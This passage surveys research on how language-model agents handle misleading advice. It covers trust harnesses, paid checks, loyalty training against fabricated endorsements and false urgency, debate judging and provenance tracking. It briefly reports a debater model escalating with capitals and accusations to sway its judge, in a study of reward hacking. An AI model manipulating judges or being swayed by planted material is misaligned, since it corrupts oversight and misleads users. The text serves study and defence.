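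How ratings change trust explains much of this. Models gave the helpful adviser's code recommendations an average rating of 0.92, which raises trust to about 0.71, and they solved 83% of the code tasks with the harness, compared with 67% alone. They gave good listings an average rating of only 0.65, which raises trust to about 0.61, and they solved 72% of the listing tasks with the harness, compared with 68% alone.

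The other settings fit the same explanation. With skill at 0.2, trust after one piece of advice can never fall low enough for the agent to ignore the advice. The agents solved every listing and code task with the helpful adviser and none with the harmful one. With skill at 0.8, trust can never rise high enough for the agent to follow the advice, and the agents scored about the same as they did alone. The website tasks are harder to interpret because trust changes over several decisions, and the models rated even good links just 0.05 on average.

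Without any adviser, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the harness at its measured setting gained 2.7 percentage points when the adviser was helpful and lost 4.3 when the adviser was harmful. On these averages, the harness is the best of the four options only when between about 61% and 68% of advisers are helpful, and its lead is less than half a point. Ignoring all advice works better below that range, and having no defence works better above it. The warning prompt is never the best option.

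This is partly because the agents were already good at the tasks. Robinson and colleagues point out that a strong performer has little to gain from advice and much to lose. A less skilled agent would set τ lower and listen more often, provided it could still recognise a good action. The harness is less effective when agents judge actions poorly. In the Sokoban puzzles, where models rated harmful moves too generously, the warning prompt worked better than the harness.

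The harness also needs three queries per decision and produced more output on average than the warning prompt, but its ratings let the agent's owner see why the agent took or refused advice. A variant could ask the model to rate its own choice as well as the adviser's and take the one with the higher rating. The agent would then not discard a recommendation rated 0.8 for an unrated action.

### Deciding what to check

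When an agent can't judge a claim by looking at it, it may be able to pay for a check. Consider again the car that is worth 10 if good and 0 if bad, at a price of 7. If p is the buyer's probability that the car is good, a perfect inspection is worth

- 3p when p is below 0.7, because it lets the buyer pick out good cars it would have refused
- 7(1 − p) when p is above 0.7, because it saves the buyer from bad cars it would have bought

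An inspection's value peaks at 2.1, when p is 0.7. For the seller who calls 60% of bad cars good, p is 0.625 and an inspection is worth about 1.9. If p is 0.98, it is worth only 0.14. Checking is worthwhile when the answer could change the decision, so a receiver that checks every doubtful claim will waste money on claims that hardly matter.

Inspections can also deter lies, but they cannot eliminate them if the buyer inspects only when inspecting saves more than it costs. Suppose an inspection costs 0.7. Once fewer than one in ten "good" claims are false, inspecting costs more than it saves, so the buyer stops and lying becomes profitable again. The buyer could avoid this by committing to inspect a random share of cars, regardless of their sellers' records. Warrants instead pay the buyer for each lie it exposes.

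In MixTalk, overspending on checks was the main weakness of several receivers. Mahmud and colleagues tried to correct it in Grok 4.1 Fast with Tournament Oracle Policy Distillation (TOPD), a method that needs no retraining. They found the highest-scoring receiver in each tournament episode and kept the episodes in which the sender had also done well, so that the lessons came from strong opponents. From these they calculated how often the best receivers checked each claimed attribute and how much they spent. They then added these statistics to Grok's prompt, along with a spending limit 25% above the best receivers' average.

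| Change in Grok's results | Small setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | −5.1% | −23.6% |
| Score | +0.8% | +6.5% |
| Spending on checks | −3.1% | −18.7% |

Regret here is Grok's average shortfall from the best receiver in each episode, measured against the sender that produced the largest shortfall. In the large setting, regret fell 23.6% after the change, from 0.23 to about 0.18.

Mahmud and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to lower checking costs with no loss of accuracy, but the figures suggest a small loss. Applied to Grok's earlier results in the large setting, the percentages imply that its checking costs fell by about 0.05, while its score, which is accuracy minus checking costs, rose by only about 0.03. With the playbook, Grok spent less on checks but probably got no better at detecting lies.

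The test also replayed the senders' original messages, so no sender could adapt. A sender that learned which attributes the playbook usually leaves unchecked could lie about those instead.

### Training agents to keep to authorised evidence

A more expensive approach is to train the model to resist being misled. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to protect their user's private information and to resist manipulation. In the manipulation tasks, a model chooses between options in areas such as financial advice and shopping. It receives the user's constraints, authorised evidence, and added material such as fabricated endorsements or false urgency. The correct choice is the one the authorised evidence supports.

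The training method, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same task, scores each one, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. For manipulation, the score is

R = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F

D is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise. F measures, from 0 to 1, how well authorised evidence supports the model's stated reasons. A correct decision scores 1 if its reasons are fully supported and 0.5 if they are unsupported, while a wrong decision scores −0.5 at best. Training to prevent leaks used a live opponent that tried to infer the user's secrets from each reply, but the manipulative material was fixed in advance.

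The table compares the original models, the same models with a prompt that asked them to reason about loyalty, and the trained models.

| Model | Correct decisions: original | Prompted | Trained | Supported reasons: original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 73% | 66% | 62% | 69% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 64% | 71% | 71% | 74% | 99% |
| Marin-8B | 52% | 54% | 80% | 46% | 49% | 95% |

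Training improved every model, though for Qwen the loyalty prompt produced more correct decisions than training did and took far fewer resources. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 88% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%, and the loyalty prompt lowered both rates slightly. Training also reduced leaks. Marin, for example, leaked 57% of the sensitive information before training and 13% after. Training did not lower Qwen's scores on four tests of mathematics and story understanding, although this result comes from a single training run.

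Huang and colleagues then examined a sample of the trained Marin model's answers by hand. Its main failure was what they call decision drift, in which the model mostly avoids the fabricated claims but reasons badly from genuine evidence and picks the wrong option, an error that better resistance to lies would not fix. This fits the model's results, in which 95% of its reasons were supported but only 80% of its decisions were correct.

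The evidence for this diagnosis is limited because a model can be swayed by a claim it does not cite. Part of the rise in supported reasons also came from the model giving fewer reasons. Comparing the trained model's decisions with and without the manipulative material would show how many errors the material still causes.

The tasks also cannot show whether a model is too sceptical of outside sources. The manipulative material is designed to contain no useful information, so a model that ignores everything outside the authorised evidence makes no mistake by doing so. A shopping agent with that habit would disregard even an honest seller's description.

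### Senders with opposed interests

A second sender who wants the opposite outcome can also help a receiver. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this case in 1986 for verifiable disclosure. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), they found that full revelation is the only equilibrium if every possible truth has some sender who wants it known.

Suppose a rival dealer also has proof of a car's quality, from 1 to 5, and wants the buyer to value the car as low as possible. Even a face-value buyer, which values an undocumented car at 3, will reach the right answer. The seller will prove the quality if it is 4 or 5, and the rival will prove it if it is 1 or 2. If neither offers proof, the car is a 3. When senders have opposing interests, the buyer therefore doesn't need to infer quality from silence, which people do poorly.

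The protection depends on both senders having the evidence. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's counterexample, two drug companies can each publish a full test of their own drug or publish nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective.

| | Rival publishes nothing | Rival publishes |
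|---|---|---|
| Company's share of consumers if it publishes nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company's share if it publishes | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does, because a test of its drug would probably disappoint and send the consumers who always buy one of the two drugs to the rival. So consumers learn nothing, although both companies would sell more if both published. If the companies merged, they would reveal everything. They would also do so as competitors if each could test the other's drug as well as its own. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competing senders are sure to reveal at least as much as colluding ones, whatever their preferences, only if each sender could alone supply any additional information that the whole group could.

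Opposed senders may also fail to inform a receiver when nobody can verify their claims. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment, competing exaggerations made communication collapse. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the receiver can process everything without effort, so no sender can bury another's evidence under useless messages. This assumption is generous for a language model reading a long exchange.

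### Language models as judges of opposing advocates

AI safety researchers have tested a related idea called debate since Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or weaker model judges between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

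*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on debate as mixed. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges who lacked full access to a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Another 2024 study found that debate without a hidden text had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate seemed to work mainly by bringing out evidence, much as the theory of verifiable disclosure would suggest.

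Relying on a one-sided adviser is riskier than using debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and climate. Both judged more accurately when a single adviser argued for the truth, but much less accurately when it argued for a falsehood. Debate produced smaller gains but was more robust, especially for Qwen, which relied on weak advisers as much as strong ones.

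Carro and colleagues compared people and models as judges of debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and the judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
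| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%, and it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 84% to 77%.

The larger gain for people does not show that they are better judges, because most of the models already knew the answers and had little left to learn, while people ended up only somewhat above the 50% they would get by guessing. To make the comparison fairer, the team wrote correct or mistaken beliefs into the models' instructions so that the models started near 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60% and GPT-4o to 61%, but the other three large models' scores barely changed. Even these results are hard to interpret, since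 a model may stick to a belief because its instructions assign it.

Adding judges helped only under some conditions. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than copies with the wrong answer corrected theirs. Panels of seven judges from different models improved their accuracy from 58% to 64% by discussing the debate.

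*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies conditions under which a critic helps the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

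| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally accurate, and the judge accepted objections as evidence and checked the solution far less often than it did without a critic. Adding a critic can therefore make a credulous judge check less. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate the effects of the critic's greater accuracy, the judge's checking, and general ability.

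The successful critics helped mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more correct ones. This is a better trade-off than the vigilance harness achieved, though these critics were free to agree and had no stake in misleading the judge. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so an agent could get most of it by asking for one extra opinion.

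Extra rounds of debate may matter more when debate is part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a model judge supplied the training reward, an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge. But the extra rebuttal also let the first debater escalate, with capital letters and accusations against its opponent, and the opponent could still sway the judge easily.

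### Passed and failed security checks

Verified evidence protects a receiver only if the receiver weighs it correctly. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with an agent selling an invention. The agent had to describe the idea to attract a buyer but risked its theft. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer, can remove the risk by deleting the conversation if no deal follows. The hardware can produce an attestation, a proof that the right program is running inside.

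Ten models each discussed ten inventions under four conditions, with five runs of each. A judge model scored how much the models revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

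An unsupported statement raised disclosure by 0.14, and proof added only 0.02 more. All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation than after an unsupported statement. The effect of a passed attestation varied by model. Disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by about 71% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. But agents have some reason to react more strongly to a failed check than to a passed one, because they saw only a tool's reply, which a fake environment could imitate. Suppose a genuine environment passes the check 99% of the time and a fake one passes 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that the environment is genuine only to 55%, while a failure lowers it to 5%. This reasoning cannot justify revealing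 less after a pass than before it, or trusting an unsupported statement as readily as several models did.

### Tracing a report to its source

In groups of agents, the same report can reach a receiver through several routes, so the receiver also needs to know where each claim began. *LaunderBench* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that reports a town's founding date as widely documented. Every page it found gives the date, but all the citations lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The benchmark pairs such cases with matched ones in which at least two independent primary records support the claim, so that an agent that doubts everything does not appear discerning.

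One remedy is to attach a history to each claim. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a framework in which agents pass on each claim with its source, its evidence, whether the evidence supports it, and its route between agents. In tests, agents using the framework better preserved the meaning and origin of claims, which otherwise changed meaning and gained unsupported details as they were relayed. With this history, a reviewing agent could see that three other agents had read the same security scan and treat it as one piece of evidence.

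The framework does not verify claims or stop false ones from spreading, and a dishonest agent could invent a history as easily as a fact. The history helps against such an agent only if the receiver can check the claim against the original source. Even then, a real citation may not support the claim, or may support it but leave out contrary evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, lists these among the conditions that current systems often confuse, and describes reliably tracing meaning through agents' summaries and memories as an unsolved problem.
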